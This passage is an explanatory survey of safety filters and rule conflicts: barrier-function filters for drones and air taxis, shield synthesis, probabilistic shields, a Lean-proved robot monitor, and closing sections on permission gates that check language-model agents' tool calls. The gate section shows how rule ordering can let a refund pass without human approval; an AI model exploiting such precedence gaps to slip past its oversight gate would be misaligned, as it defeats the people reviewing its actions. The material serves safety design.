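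This is a good reason not to judge the cars by their most widely shared mistakes. A city that replaced them with human drivers because of the blackout might well have more injuries over the following year. But crash figures leave out much of the harm in these cases. For example, they don't count a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. Averages over many millions of miles also consist mostly of ordinary driving, in which the cars fail one at a time, so they give little information about a day when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once. To measure the harm on such a day, a city would need to know how long its emergency vehicles had to wait.

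## Robots whose collision limits cannot all be met at once

A robot flying among other robots may have only a fraction of a second to react, so it can't stop and wait for a person's advice as an unsure robotaxi can. Its software has to correct dangerous commands by itself. A common tool for this is the control barrier function, which is also the basis of the filter on the F-16. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, note that most results in the field cover a single limit, although most real machines have several.

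### A margin that may only shrink slowly

A control barrier function h is a safety margin, like the ones that the F-16's filter computes. If a robot must stay two metres from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall minus two metres. The filter accepts only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a rate constant that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a robot with a margin of 3 metres may approach the wall at up to 3 metres per second. With a margin of half a metre it may approach at half a metre per second, and with no margin it may not approach at all. A robot that starts with a positive margin therefore never breaks the limit, as long as it always has an action that meets the condition.

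Like the collision filter that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, this one changes the learner's action only as far as necessary:

minimise ‖u − u_learner‖², subject to the condition for every limit

Here u is the action the robot will carry out. When the conditions are linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which software can solve quickly. For a single limit, a valid barrier function guarantees by definition that a solution exists. When there are several limits, the conditions can contradict each other, so the program has no solution and the filter has no action to send to the motors. Engineers call such a filter infeasible.

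### Caught between two neighbours

Suppose a robot can move only along a line, with velocity v, which is positive to the right. One neighbour approaches from the left at speed 1 and another from the right at speed 1. The robot has a margin of 0.5 on each side, and α is 1. The left margin changes at a rate of v − 1 and the right margin at a rate of −v − 1, so the two conditions are

left: v − 1 ≥ −0.5, which means v ≥ 0.5

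right: −v − 1 ≥ −0.5, which means v ≤ −0.5

The robot could meet either condition by moving away from that neighbour, but no velocity meets both.

A designer might raise α to let the neighbours come closer. With α = 2, the conditions become v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0, so the robot may stand still. An instant later both margins are below 0.5, and the conditions contradict each other again. For any α, a suitable velocity exists only if

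α × (left margin + right margin) ≥ 2

The two rates of change add up to (v − 1) + (−v − 1) = −2, so the sum of the margins shrinks by 2 per second whatever the robot does. The margins now add up to 1, so the robot will break at least one limit within about half a second. With α = 1, the filter became infeasible half a second ago, when the margins added up to 2. With α = 10, it would become infeasible 0.4 seconds from now, a tenth of a second before the sum reaches zero. A higher rate constant only postpones the conflict and leaves less time to react.

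An infeasible filter is a warning that comes before either limit is broken, while both margins are still positive. The neighbours could slow down, or the robot could leave the line if it had room. The robot could also have avoided the conflict by staying out of the gap.

### Safe in pairs, unsafe as a group

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), Choi, Aloor and colleagues trained drones and simulated air taxis to stay out of such gaps. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each chooses its actions based on what it observes nearby.

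The team calculated in advance, for every possible situation between two robots, the closest the two would come if both did their best to stay apart. The barrier function is this distance minus the required one, so it accounts for speed, heading and how sharply each robot can turn. The calculation for air taxis took less than an hour on a graphics card. In flight, both robots solve the same quadratic program for the pair, and each carries out its own part of the solution. Two robots that start with a positive margin stay apart if both run the filter and move as the model predicts.

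This guarantee does not extend to three robots. In one simulation, three air taxis started with a positive margin for every pair and all tried to avoid one another, but they still came closer than the limit allowed. Researchers call such a state a leaky corner, meaning that a robot can still avoid each neighbour separately but not all of them together. The robot on the line is in one if its neighbours do not slow down. To find leaky corners exactly, engineers would have to repeat the calculation for whole groups of robots, and the computation required rises steeply with each robot added. Choi and colleagues point out that TCAS and similar systems are also designed on the assumption that a conflict involves no more than two aircraft. Earlier traffic planning normally ensures this, but it may not when many air taxis are flying.

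When several neighbours are close, each robot's filter includes only the one with the smallest barrier value in its program, so the most urgent limit wins. This avoids contradictory conditions but does not remove the danger of collision. If the neighbours on the line kept coming, the robot would move away from one until the other became more urgent, then turn back, while the sum of the margins shrank as fast as before.

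The training is meant to make such moments rare. Choi and colleagues calculated a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can stay safe from a neighbour whatever that neighbour does. For drones that had to stay half a metre apart, this range was one metre. They proved that if every pair has a positive margin and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range, some set of actions keeps the robot clear of all its neighbours. The robot coordinates with the neighbour within range, and each of the others can keep its distance without the robot's help.

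During training, a robot therefore receives a penalty only when two or more neighbours are within the range and approaching. The penalty grows as they get closer and approach faster. For the first half of training, the team used neither the filter nor the penalty. They then switched on the filter and gradually raised the required distance from zero, so the robots would not become too cautious to explore.

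The proof covers one robot at a time, so two neighbours that both avoid that robot may still hit each other. The penalty only discourages crowding, so a trained robot can still fly into a crowd. Choi and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only for pairs of robots.

### Drones and air taxis

The team compared nine ways of training simulated drones, running 100 episodes of each in three scenarios. With the filter on, no drone came too close to another unless it had started too close. The training methods differed in efficiency. In the scenario with six drones, those given the full training reached an average of 2.42 of their three waypoints and had several neighbours within the conflict range 15.1 per cent of the time. Drones trained without the filter or any penalty reached an average of 2.11 waypoints and had several neighbours within that range 21.9 per cent of the time.

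A different penalty, applied whenever the filter corrected a drone, reduced crowding to 6.9 per cent, but drones trained this way reached only 1.74 waypoints. The simplest way to avoid corrections is to stay away from places that other drones also need to visit. In the three-drone scenario, training with the filter and no penalty worked slightly better than the full method, so the full method's penalty seems to help mainly in denser traffic.

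Choi and colleagues also compared their layered method with DG-PPO, which learns a barrier function without a model of the drones, and with a filter that uses a standard exponential barrier function. All three did well with four drones, the number used in training. With eight drones arranged in two lines, DG-PPO's drones were too close together in 9.1 per cent of the recorded data and the standard filter's in 8.8 per cent, compared with none for the layered method. These figures come from just 25 episodes per method, and DG-PPO had less information to work with.

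In a hardware test, three small Crazyflie drones flew through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the full training but took 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint and it had to come round again. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so the test did not include errors from onboard sensors.

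Air taxis are harder to keep apart than drones, which can hover as a fallback. The simulated taxis had to fly at 60 knots or more to stay in the air. At their normal speed of 57 metres per second and maximum turn rate of 0.1 radians per second, their tightest turn has a radius of 570 metres, which is more than the required separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres). In one scenario, eight taxis merged into a corridor to San Francisco, and in the other, 16 flew along two crossing corridors. The table gives mean travel times and the share of the recorded data in which taxis were too close.

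| Training | Merging: time | Merging: too close | Crossing: time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was fastest in both scenarios. It more than halved the share of dangerous moments where traffic merged, but it was hardly safer than training with no safety measures where the corridors crossed. Even the best result included some dangerous moments, so the lack of a guarantee matters in practice for aircraft that cannot stop. Choi and colleagues present the scenarios as emergencies in which central traffic control has failed in crowded airspace.

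### Proving that limits are compatible

Some sets of limits can never make the filter infeasible. Suppose the robot on the line has a fixed wall on each side instead of two moving neighbours, with margins of 0.5 and α = 1 as before. The left wall requires v ≥ −0.5 and the right wall v ≤ 0.5. If the robot moves 0.3 to the right, the conditions become v ≥ −0.8 and v ≤ 0.2. The range of permitted velocities shifts but stays 1 wide, because the two margins always add up to the distance available between the walls.

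Cohen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of machines. The designer can set fixed lower and upper limits on as many quantities as the machine has independent controls, such as the height and sideways position of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each quantity must respond to the controls in a way that the others do not duplicate. The conditions are then compatible in every state the proof covers, and the filter's output changes smoothly enough for the theory to apply. A formula gives the best action directly, so the robot does not need to run a solver. They illustrate the method with a simulated drone.

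The proof assumes that the controls have no limits. A real drone climbing fast towards a ceiling may need to brake harder than it can. The result also does not cover moving neighbours, since the distance between them can shrink.

### Merging thousands of limits into one

Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, gave a drone one combined collision limit. In simplified form, the combined margin is

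h = −(1/κ) × log( e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + … )

When κ is large, the combined margin is slightly less than the smallest individual margin. With κ = 20, the value used in flight, two margins of 0.5 combine to about 0.465. The filter acts as if there were one virtual obstacle at a weighted average of the real ones, with the nearest weighted most.

The drone's rotors also cannot pull it downwards, so it has a second limit, a minimum thrust. Harms and colleagues show that this limit can conflict with the combined collision limit only when the virtual obstacle lies exactly in the direction of thrust, which is directly above an upright drone. These states occupy zero volume in the space of possible states, and the drone can leave them by tilting. Near them, however, it may have to tilt extremely fast, and the analysis does not include a maximum turning speed.

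Merging the limits into one condition can still leave a robot with no permitted velocity. For the robot between two neighbours at equal distances, the virtual obstacle is at the robot's own position. Moving either way then makes no immediate difference to the combined margin, and no velocity meets the condition. Harms and colleagues do not check for this in flight, because checking would be impractical with arbitrary obstacles. They rely on the idealised case in which only the nearest obstacle counts.

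The main advantage is speed. On a laptop's processor, computing the combined limit took 0.26 milliseconds with ten obstacles, 0.49 with a thousand and 3.4 with ten thousand. A graphics card cut the time for ten thousand obstacles to 0.9 milliseconds. On the real drone, the filter ran 100 times a second and used the 400 nearest occupied cells of a map built from laser scans.

The team first ordered the drone to fly straight down a cluttered hallway at one metre per second. The filter steered it around some obstacles and over another, until it reached a dead end and hovered. In a forest, an operator then tried to crash it into trees and the ground. The drone kept its distance from every mapped obstacle in both tests. The combined margin fell slightly below zero at times in the hallway and often in the forest, where there was some wind. The theory therefore did not hold exactly, but the required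 distance of half a metre left enough room for the errors.

### Finding the contradiction and dropping a limit

If nobody can rule out a conflict in advance, the robot can test for one at every step. Rousseas and Panagou (2025), in *Feasibility Evaluation of Quadratic Programs for Constrained Control*, do this with a linear program, a simpler problem than the quadratic one. The idea goes back to a nineteenth-century result now known as Farkas' lemma. A set of linear conditions has no solution exactly when someone can multiply the conditions by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a plainly false statement. The conditions on the line are

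−v ≤ −0.5

v ≤ −0.5

and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1. The linear program searches for such multipliers. If its best value grows without limit, the conditions contradict each other.

Rousseas and Panagou timed the test on random problems with up to 1,000 conditions and 50 control variables. It was faster than both solving the quadratic program and the older tests they compared. Many of the larger problems probably had no solution, so the timings mainly reflect how quickly each method detects a contradiction.

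Once the robot detects a conflict, it has to choose which limits to keep. The designer first divides them into hard limits, which always apply, and soft ones, which the robot may drop. In one example, Rousseas and Panagou checked every combination of five soft limits and kept the largest compatible set, dropping two. The number of combinations doubles with every soft limit, so they also tried a shortcut that checks only combinations differing by one limit from the current one. The shortcut takes much less computation but can miss the best set.

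*Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search with a linear program that finds the largest ball that fits inside the set of permitted actions. If the conditions conflict, the radius is negative, and its size is the smallest amount by which all of them would have to be loosened for an action to satisfy them all. For the robot on the line, the radius is −0.5, because loosening both conditions by 0.5 makes v = 0 acceptable.

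The same calculation identifies a small group of limits that cannot all be met together. With m control variables, the group has at most m + 1 members, so a robot that controls its movement in three dimensions has at most four candidates for removal, even if it has hundreds of limits. The algorithm tries removing each soft limit in the group, drops the one whose removal helps most, and repeats until the remaining limits are compatible. It restores dropped limits when they are compatible with the others again. Rousseas and colleagues report that in simulations the method performed about as well as existing ones while using less computation.

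Dropping a limit and loosening several lead to different behaviour. The table shows both for the robot on the line, with α = 1 and neighbours that keep approaching.

| Response | Velocity at first | Left margin runs out | Right margin runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the left limit, drop the right | 0.5 | never | after 0.32 s |
| Loosen both equally | 0 | after 0.5 s | after 0.5 s |
| Keep the right limit, drop the left | −0.5 | after 0.32 s | never |

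Loosening both limits delays the first breach by almost a fifth of a second, which might give a neighbour time to react, but it leads to two breaches instead of one. Rousseas and colleagues criticise loosening because it can produce many small breaches when the robot could have kept most of its limits in full. For collision limits, the extra time may matter more than avoiding the second breach.

Neither selection method would produce this table by itself, because both assume that the hard limits are always compatible. Rousseas and colleagues say designers should make safety limits hard, but then both limits on the line would be hard and the algorithm would have nothing to drop. Selection helps when avoiding a collision conflicts with something less important, such as arriving on time. Counting how many soft limits the robot keeps also treats them as equally important, as the score in the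 Pac-Man supervisor did.

### Enforcing limits in order

Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, let the designer rank the limits on any number of levels. They define an operation called a prioritized intersection. If Z₁ is the set of actions that meet the higher limit and Z₂ the set that meet the lower one, then

Z₁ prioritized over Z₂ = the actions in Z₁ that violate Z₂ least

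If the limits are compatible, this gives exactly the actions that meet both. If they conflict, it still gives at least one action, provided some action meets the top limit. The software then combines the result with the third level in the same way and continues down the ranking.

If the designer ranks the left neighbour above the right one, the robot on the line must choose v ≥ 0.5. Among these velocities, 0.5 violates the right limit least, which gives the first row of the table. With the opposite ranking, the robot moves at −0.5. The designer can also put both limits on one level, where the method minimises a weighted sum of squared violations. With equal weights, the sum is (0.5 − v)² + (v + 0.5)², which is smallest at v = 0, so the robot stands still.

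This is the lexicographic order that the merchant agent used, applied to limits in a single control problem. Arnström and Garofalo's method solves one quadratic program for each level below the top, starting each program from the solution of the one before. With six levels, it solves five programs, while the rulebook controller by Xiao and colleagues may need up to 64 attempts. The method requires linear conditions, so a designer has to approximate curved limits, such as a required distance around an obstacle.

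On random problems with ten levels and 50 variables, the solver was faster than two leading alternatives, lexls and NIPM. The difference was largest when most conditions were inequalities, as they usually are in control problems.

Arnström and Garofalo then simulated a car driving at constant speed with six levels of limits. The mechanical range of the steering came first, followed by tyre slip, staying on the road and three obstacles. No path avoided all three obstacles. When they changed the order of the obstacles, the car took a different path and broke the limits for the lower-ranked ones where necessary. The software finished its calculations within the 10 milliseconds available for each step, although it took longer when limits conflicted. Arnström and Garofalo conclude that lexls and NIPM would have been too slow for this.

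The simulated car had advance information about when each obstacle would appear and which part of the road it would block. It planned 30 steps (0.3 seconds) ahead, which is six metres at 20 metres per second. Within that distance, the ranking determined which obstacle the car hit. The car could only steer because the model kept its speed constant, whereas one that could also brake might have slowed down if it had planned further ahead.

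## Checking a rule set before the system runs

Designers can do more about a conflict if they find it before the system runs, while they can still change the rules or the machine. They can check for conflicts using the compatibility proof for control barrier functions or shield synthesis. Shield synthesis computes a shield from a model and a set of formal rules, and shows whether any controller could keep those rules.

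### A game against the surroundings

Shield synthesis treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. The algorithm assumes that the environment will always choose the worst possible response for the agent, however unlikely.

Könighofer and colleagues explain the calculation with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells, where a south-west wind can push it to the north-east. The algorithm first lists the unsafe cells, which contain buildings. It then adds every cell from which the wind can carry the drone into a listed cell, whatever the drone does. Suppose the drone must fly north or east from a cell, and there is a building to the north-east. The wind can push the drone into the building either way, so the algorithm adds the cell. It repeats this step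 until it finds no more cells to add.

The remaining cells form the winning region. From any of them, the drone has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the wind does, and the shield permits exactly those actions. If the drone starts outside this region, no shield or other controller can guarantee safety in this model.

In one simulation, a second drone could try to cause a collision at any moment. The shielded learner never collided, even during training, and it learned its task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. The computation time grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Current methods handle models with billions of states, but some real applications may need far more.

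### Rules that can hold but that nobody can guarantee

A rule set is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives two reasons why a rule set may be unrealizable. The rules may be unsatisfiable, meaning that no sequence of events satisfies them all, or they may be satisfiable but the environment can force the system to break a rule.

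Consider an invented lift controller that operates only the door and has two rules:

- Open the door within one step of a request.
- Never open the door while the lift is moving.

The rules are satisfiable because the controller can follow both in some situations. If nobody presses the button, it can keep the door closed. If somebody presses the button while the lift is standing still, it can open the door. But if somebody presses the button at the start of a long ride, the controller must open the door immediately or at the next step, and the lift is moving at both steps. The rule set is therefore unrealizable, because no controller can guarantee that it will follow both rules whatever the passengers do.

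Whether the controller can keep both rules depends on what it controls. If it also decided when the lift moves, it could keep both by never moving the lift. The rule set would be realizable but the lift would be useless, so designers also need rules about what the machine must achieve.

To repair an unrealizable rule set, designers first need to know which rules conflict. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) describes how to search for cores, which are groups of rules that no controller can guarantee together but that become realizable if designers remove any one rule. A rule set can have several cores, and changing a single rule can repair the whole set only if that rule belongs to every core.

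Designers can also keep the rules unchanged and assume more about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) discusses a system that must grant requests but may not do so while it receives a "cancel" signal. If the signal never stops, the system can never grant anything. To solve the problem, it is enough to assume that the signal eventually stops after a request, rather than that it never occurs. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) derives such assumptions automatically from the strategy that the environment would use to make the system break a rule.

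For the invented lift, designers could assume that nobody presses the button during a ride. The rules would then be realizable, but the guarantee would no longer hold once a passenger pressed the button during a ride.

*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) keeps the conflicting rules and looks for a controller that satisfies them as far as possible. For example, a robot waiter gets partial credit for repeatedly serving a table promptly, even if not every time.

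### Explaining why a shield cannot be built

When a rule set is unrealizable, software can compute a winning strategy for the environment, but the strategy is often too large for people to understand. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short sequence of events that forces the system to break a rule.

Their method "unrolls" the rules by writing out a separate copy for each time step. It starts with one step and adds more until it finds an explanation or reaches a limit. For the lift, let m mean that the lift is moving, r that somebody presses the button and o that the door is open. With only one step, the method finds nothing, because the controller could still open the door later. With two steps, the question is

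∃ m₀, r₀, m₁, r₁ ∀ o₀, o₁: at least one rule is broken

Here ∃ means "there is a choice of" and ∀ means "for every choice of". The formula asks whether the lift and its passengers can behave in such a way that every way of operating the door breaks a rule. They can, and the solver would return the explanation

m₀ = true, r₀ = true, m₁ = true

In words, somebody presses the button while the lift is moving, and the lift is still moving one step later.

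Rodríguez and colleagues call this explanation unconditional because the same events force a breach whatever the controller does. Some unrealizable rule sets have no such explanation. Suppose every trip lasts three steps, passengers can press the button only once, and the controller decides when the lift leaves but must make a trip within ten steps. A press at a time fixed in advance can't force a breach, because the lift may be standing still then. But a passenger can force one by waiting until the lift moves and then pressing. This explanation is conditional because the timing of the press depends on what the controller does.

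Any explanation the method finds proves that the rules are unrealizable, but failing to find an unconditional one does not prove that they are realizable. For rules that a finite sequence of events can break, if the rules are unrealizable, the search for a conditional explanation will eventually succeed, but it may take far too long.

The team tested two versions of each of eight industrial rule sets. With the faster of their two techniques, searching 100 steps for an unconditional explanation took 8 to 14 seconds, plus up to 7 seconds of preparation. Searching 10 steps for a conditional explanation took 6 to 89 minutes, and at 20 steps only half of the 16 searches finished. The tests measured speed, not whether the explanations help engineers repair their rules.

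In one example, developers trained a drone to reach a goal and then found that no shield could keep it from colliding in turbulent wind. An unconditional explanation showed that the turbulence in the model was too strong for any action to overcome. A conditional one relied on the wind changing direction from one step to the next, which the team considered unrealistic. The developers could therefore limit the wind in the model until a shield existed. That shield would protect a real drone only if real wind stayed within those limits.

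### Repairing the rules during operation

Assumptions about the environment can also fail after engineers build the shield. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects such failures and rewrites the rules while the agent is running.

Their first test is a mine pump with two rules. The pump must run after the water rises too high, and it must be off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. These rules are realizable only if high water and methane never occur together. When a monitor detects both, the system pauses the agent and repairs the rule set in three stages:

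1. It weakens the assumptions so that they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the rules are still realizable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
3. If they are not, it works out how the surroundings could force a breach and weakens the rules until no such strategy remains.

In the mine, the system drops the assumption and then requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane, so the methane rule takes priority. Limiting the methane rule to times of low water would remove the contradiction equally well, but Georgescu and colleagues justify their choice by the danger of pumping in methane. The software can find the contradiction and propose repairs, but somebody still has to judge which harm is worse.

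The team proves that the repaired rules are realizable, that the new assumptions fit the observed events, and that neither the rules nor the assumptions are stricter than before. An empty rule set would also meet these conditions, so the theorem does not show that the repaired rules are still safe. The search tries smaller changes first to avoid repairs that discard too much.

The team trained the agents in a mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it failed. The reward is negative because it consists of deductions, such as electricity costs and penalties for high water.

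| Controller | Average reward in tests | Test episodes that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learner trained with a penalty for breaches (PPO-Lagrangian) | −691 | 1% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

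The comparison favours the adaptive shield, because success was measured against the repaired rule set and most of the other methods received no information about the new priority. The fixed controller received it, but followed a single strategy and could not learn to pump when electricity was cheap.

In the second test, an agent played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The original shield assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the tests consumption doubled once 48 units were left. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and, according to the team's published repair record, removed two of the rescue goals. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test with the original shield and in none with the adaptive shield.

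A monitor cannot check some assumptions in this way. The team also required that high water in the mine always eventually recede. Since methane could in theory stay forever, they had to assume that it repeatedly clears for two steps in a row. However long methane has been present, it might still clear later, so a monitor can only warn that the assumption looks doubtful.

Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can be slow for large rule sets. That delay may be acceptable for a pump, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop to wait for a new shield.

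### When safety is a probability

When no shield can rule out a breach, designers may accept a small risk of one. The shield then has to limit the total risk over many decisions.

A simple shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the chance of disaster within a set limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an agent that takes four steps. At each step, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the limit for the whole run is 10 per cent. The shield permits the risky action every time because the agent might take only safe actions from then on. If the agent takes the risk at all four steps, its chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

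*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any limit between 0 and 100 per cent on the probability of an unsafe outcome, there are models in which no shield can both block every unsafe policy and avoid interfering with safe ones. When the limit is zero, a shield can do both.

In their example, the limit on the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and the agent is equally likely to be sent to either of two places. In each place, it can act safely or take an action that always leads to disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one place has a risk of 50 per cent, which is within the limit, but one that takes it in both has a risk of 100 per cent. When the agent is about to take the disastrous action in one place, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may therefore interfere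 with a policy that is within the limit, but if the shield allows such actions in both places, the risk exceeds the limit.

Heck and colleagues keep the safety guarantee and accept some unnecessary interference. Their shield initially permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of the agent's choices in order, permitting each one if the worst combination of permitted choices would still stay within the limit. The order of the record therefore affects which risks the agent may take. In the example, the reckless action that comes first uses up the whole allowance, and the other stays forbidden. The shield can also learn during operation, but it can permit new choices only at the end of a run, because changing the permissions during a run can let unsafe policies through.

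The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and had a crash limit of 20 per cent.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical, permits only the safest actions | 0% | 21% |
| Limits the added risk of each action separately | 24% | 100% |
| Built from recorded choices | 20% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |

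However, when the drone chose its actions at random, the two new shields in the table allowed no more of its choices than the classical shield did.

All these calculations require the exact probability of every result of every action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact probabilities with intervals estimated from samples, and computes a shield for the worst values within them. If a robot has made a move 100 times without falling, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0 to 3.6 per cent. After 1,000 moves without a fall, the upper limit is 0.37 per cent.

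The intervals widen when many of them must be right at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.995 per cent to give 95 per cent confidence overall. The upper end of an interval after 100 safe moves is then about 10 per cent. A lack of data can therefore make a rule set unrealizable. In one version of Pac-Man, the team could not build a shield from small samples because the intervals were too wide to meet the safety limit.

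Their shield also solves the problem of the two places by requiring more information from the agent. The agent has a violation budget, the probability of a breach it may still incur. Before each step, it must divide this budget among the possible next states so that the expected budget does not grow, even in the worst case. In the example, the agent starts with 50 per cent and can assign 100 per cent to the first place and none to the second, which allows it to be reckless only in the first. Because the agent commits to this division before chance decides where it goes, the shield can block unsafe policies without excluding safe ones. The impossibility proof covers shields that receive no such commitment.

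In tests on six simulated tasks, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from the best single estimate of each probability often did not, especially with few samples. Each measured rate comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so the mathematical proof is stronger evidence than the test results.

The proof holds with 95 per cent confidence if the samples come from the system in which the agent will work. The team took its samples from simulators, and any errors in a real robot's simulator would carry over to its shield. Sampling also cannot show that an unseen event is impossible, so designers must know which events can happen or assume a minimum probability for each. If they assume that every possible event has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the guarantee does not cover a gust that occurs once in a million flights.

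### A monitor proved correct in Lean

Even if a rule set is free of contradictions, programmers can make mistakes when they turn it into software. A proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and which checks every logical step, can help exclude such mistakes. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so a computer can run the same definitions that the proofs are about. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, used Lean to build a monitor for people who work beside robots.

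The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and operating mode, the contact force, whether anyone is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. Engineers set four thresholds: a warning distance, a shorter stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. The monitor first assigns a risk level based on distance. It then raises the level if the speed, force or emergency signal requires a higher one, but never lowers it, so the most serious breach determines the level if several limits are broken at once.

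Each level permits certain actions, and the monitor picks the least restrictive level. The table's last column lists the seven scenarios in Rashid's case study of an assembly task.

| Risk level | Permitted actions | Action chosen | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Continue, slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Continue | Nobody present; person at a safe distance |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down | Person within the warning distance; robot too fast |
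| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop | Person too close; contact force too high |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop | Emergency signal |

The rules permit an emergency stop at every level, so the monitor always has an action to choose and the rules can never conflict. This works only because the design treats stopping as safe in every situation. If a robot arm is pressing somebody's hand against a table, the safest response may be to move back, but that is not one of the four actions.

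Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for all thresholds and readings. First, the monitor always chooses an action that its table permits for the current risk level. Second, it lets the robot continue without restriction only if that level is "safe". Third, no permitted action is less restrictive than the one it chooses. He also proves that the monitor produces the listed results in all seven scenarios.

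The theorems are simple, and a careful reader could check the table by hand. The main benefit is that the proofs apply directly to the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches the design. The scenarios were entered as data, and Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

### What the proof assumes

The theorems hold for all thresholds, including unsafe ones. For example, if an engineer sets the warning distance to one centimetre and the stop distance to half a centimetre, the monitor will let the robot continue at its normal speed until it almost touches somebody. Rashid intends the stop distance to be shorter than the warning distance, but the theorems do not depend on this.

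The proof also assumes that the sensor readings are correct. If a camera fails to detect a person, the monitor may correctly derive "safe" from false information. Correct readings can also come too late, because the monitor checks each moment separately and does not predict what will happen next. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to stop. The person covers 80 centimetres in that time. If the rules require a stop when a person comes within 50 centimetres, the monitor will trigger the stop as required, but the person will reach the robot while it is still moving. Rashid leaves prediction to future work.

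"Least restrictive" depends on an order that Rashid wrote into the definitions, from continuing (0) to an emergency stop (3). Lean can check that the monitor follows this order, but not that the order suits a particular workplace. The monitor's table permits an emergency stop even when the risk level is "safe", but if the stop cuts the power to a gripper, the robot may drop a heavy part on someone.

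## Language-model agents behind rule-checking gates

A language-model agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write text. It acts by writing a tool call, a request such as "refund €180 on order 4417", which another program carries out. A gate is a monitor that checks each call against a written rule set before the program runs it, then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.

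The gate enforces its rules whether or not the model understands them. Anthropic explains that in the coding agent Claude Code, prompt instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the gate allows. The gate therefore needs its own way to decide which rule takes precedence when a call matches several rules that give different answers.

### One refund, three answers

Suppose a customer bought a coffee machine for €180 in a sale, and it arrived faulty. The shop's agent requests a refund, and three rules match the call:

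- The agent may refund a sale item that arrived faulty.
- A member of staff must approve any refund above €100.
- The agent must not refund sale items.

The outcome depends on how the gate orders the rules.

| Method | Rule that decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deny beats approve beats allow | The prohibition | The gate refuses the refund |
| The more specific rule wins, counting conditions | The permission | The customer gets the money at once |
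| Priority list: approval 300, permission 200, prohibition 100 | The approval rule | A member of staff decides |

Under the second method, the permission suspends the prohibition because it has the same condition (a sale item) plus another (a fault). Neither the permission nor the approval rule is a special case of the other, because the permission concerns the item and the approval rule concerns the amount. A gate that breaks the tie by counting conditions applies the permission, which has two conditions to the approval rule's one, and pays out €180 without anyone checking.

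With a priority list, any of the three rules can win, depending on who assigns the numbers. Microsoft's *Conditional policies*, a tutorial for its agent toolkit, gives the example of a security team and a product team writing separate rule sets for the same agent. If the teams number their rules independently, readers cannot tell from a 200 in one list and a 100 in the other which rule matters more.

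Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, regardless of how specific they are. The order in Docker's *Permissions* is deny, allow, ask. If the shop dropped its prohibition, Claude Code's order would require a member of staff to approve the refund, while Docker's would allow it without approval.

### Why let the prohibition win

Cedar, an open-source language for access rules developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), has rules that permit and rules that forbid. It decides each request in three steps:

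1. If any forbid rule matches, deny the request.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Every request gets exactly one answer, and the order of the rules doesn't matter, because each step depends only on whether a matching rule exists. In a list where the first match wins, by contrast, putting a rule in the wrong place can change the outcome.

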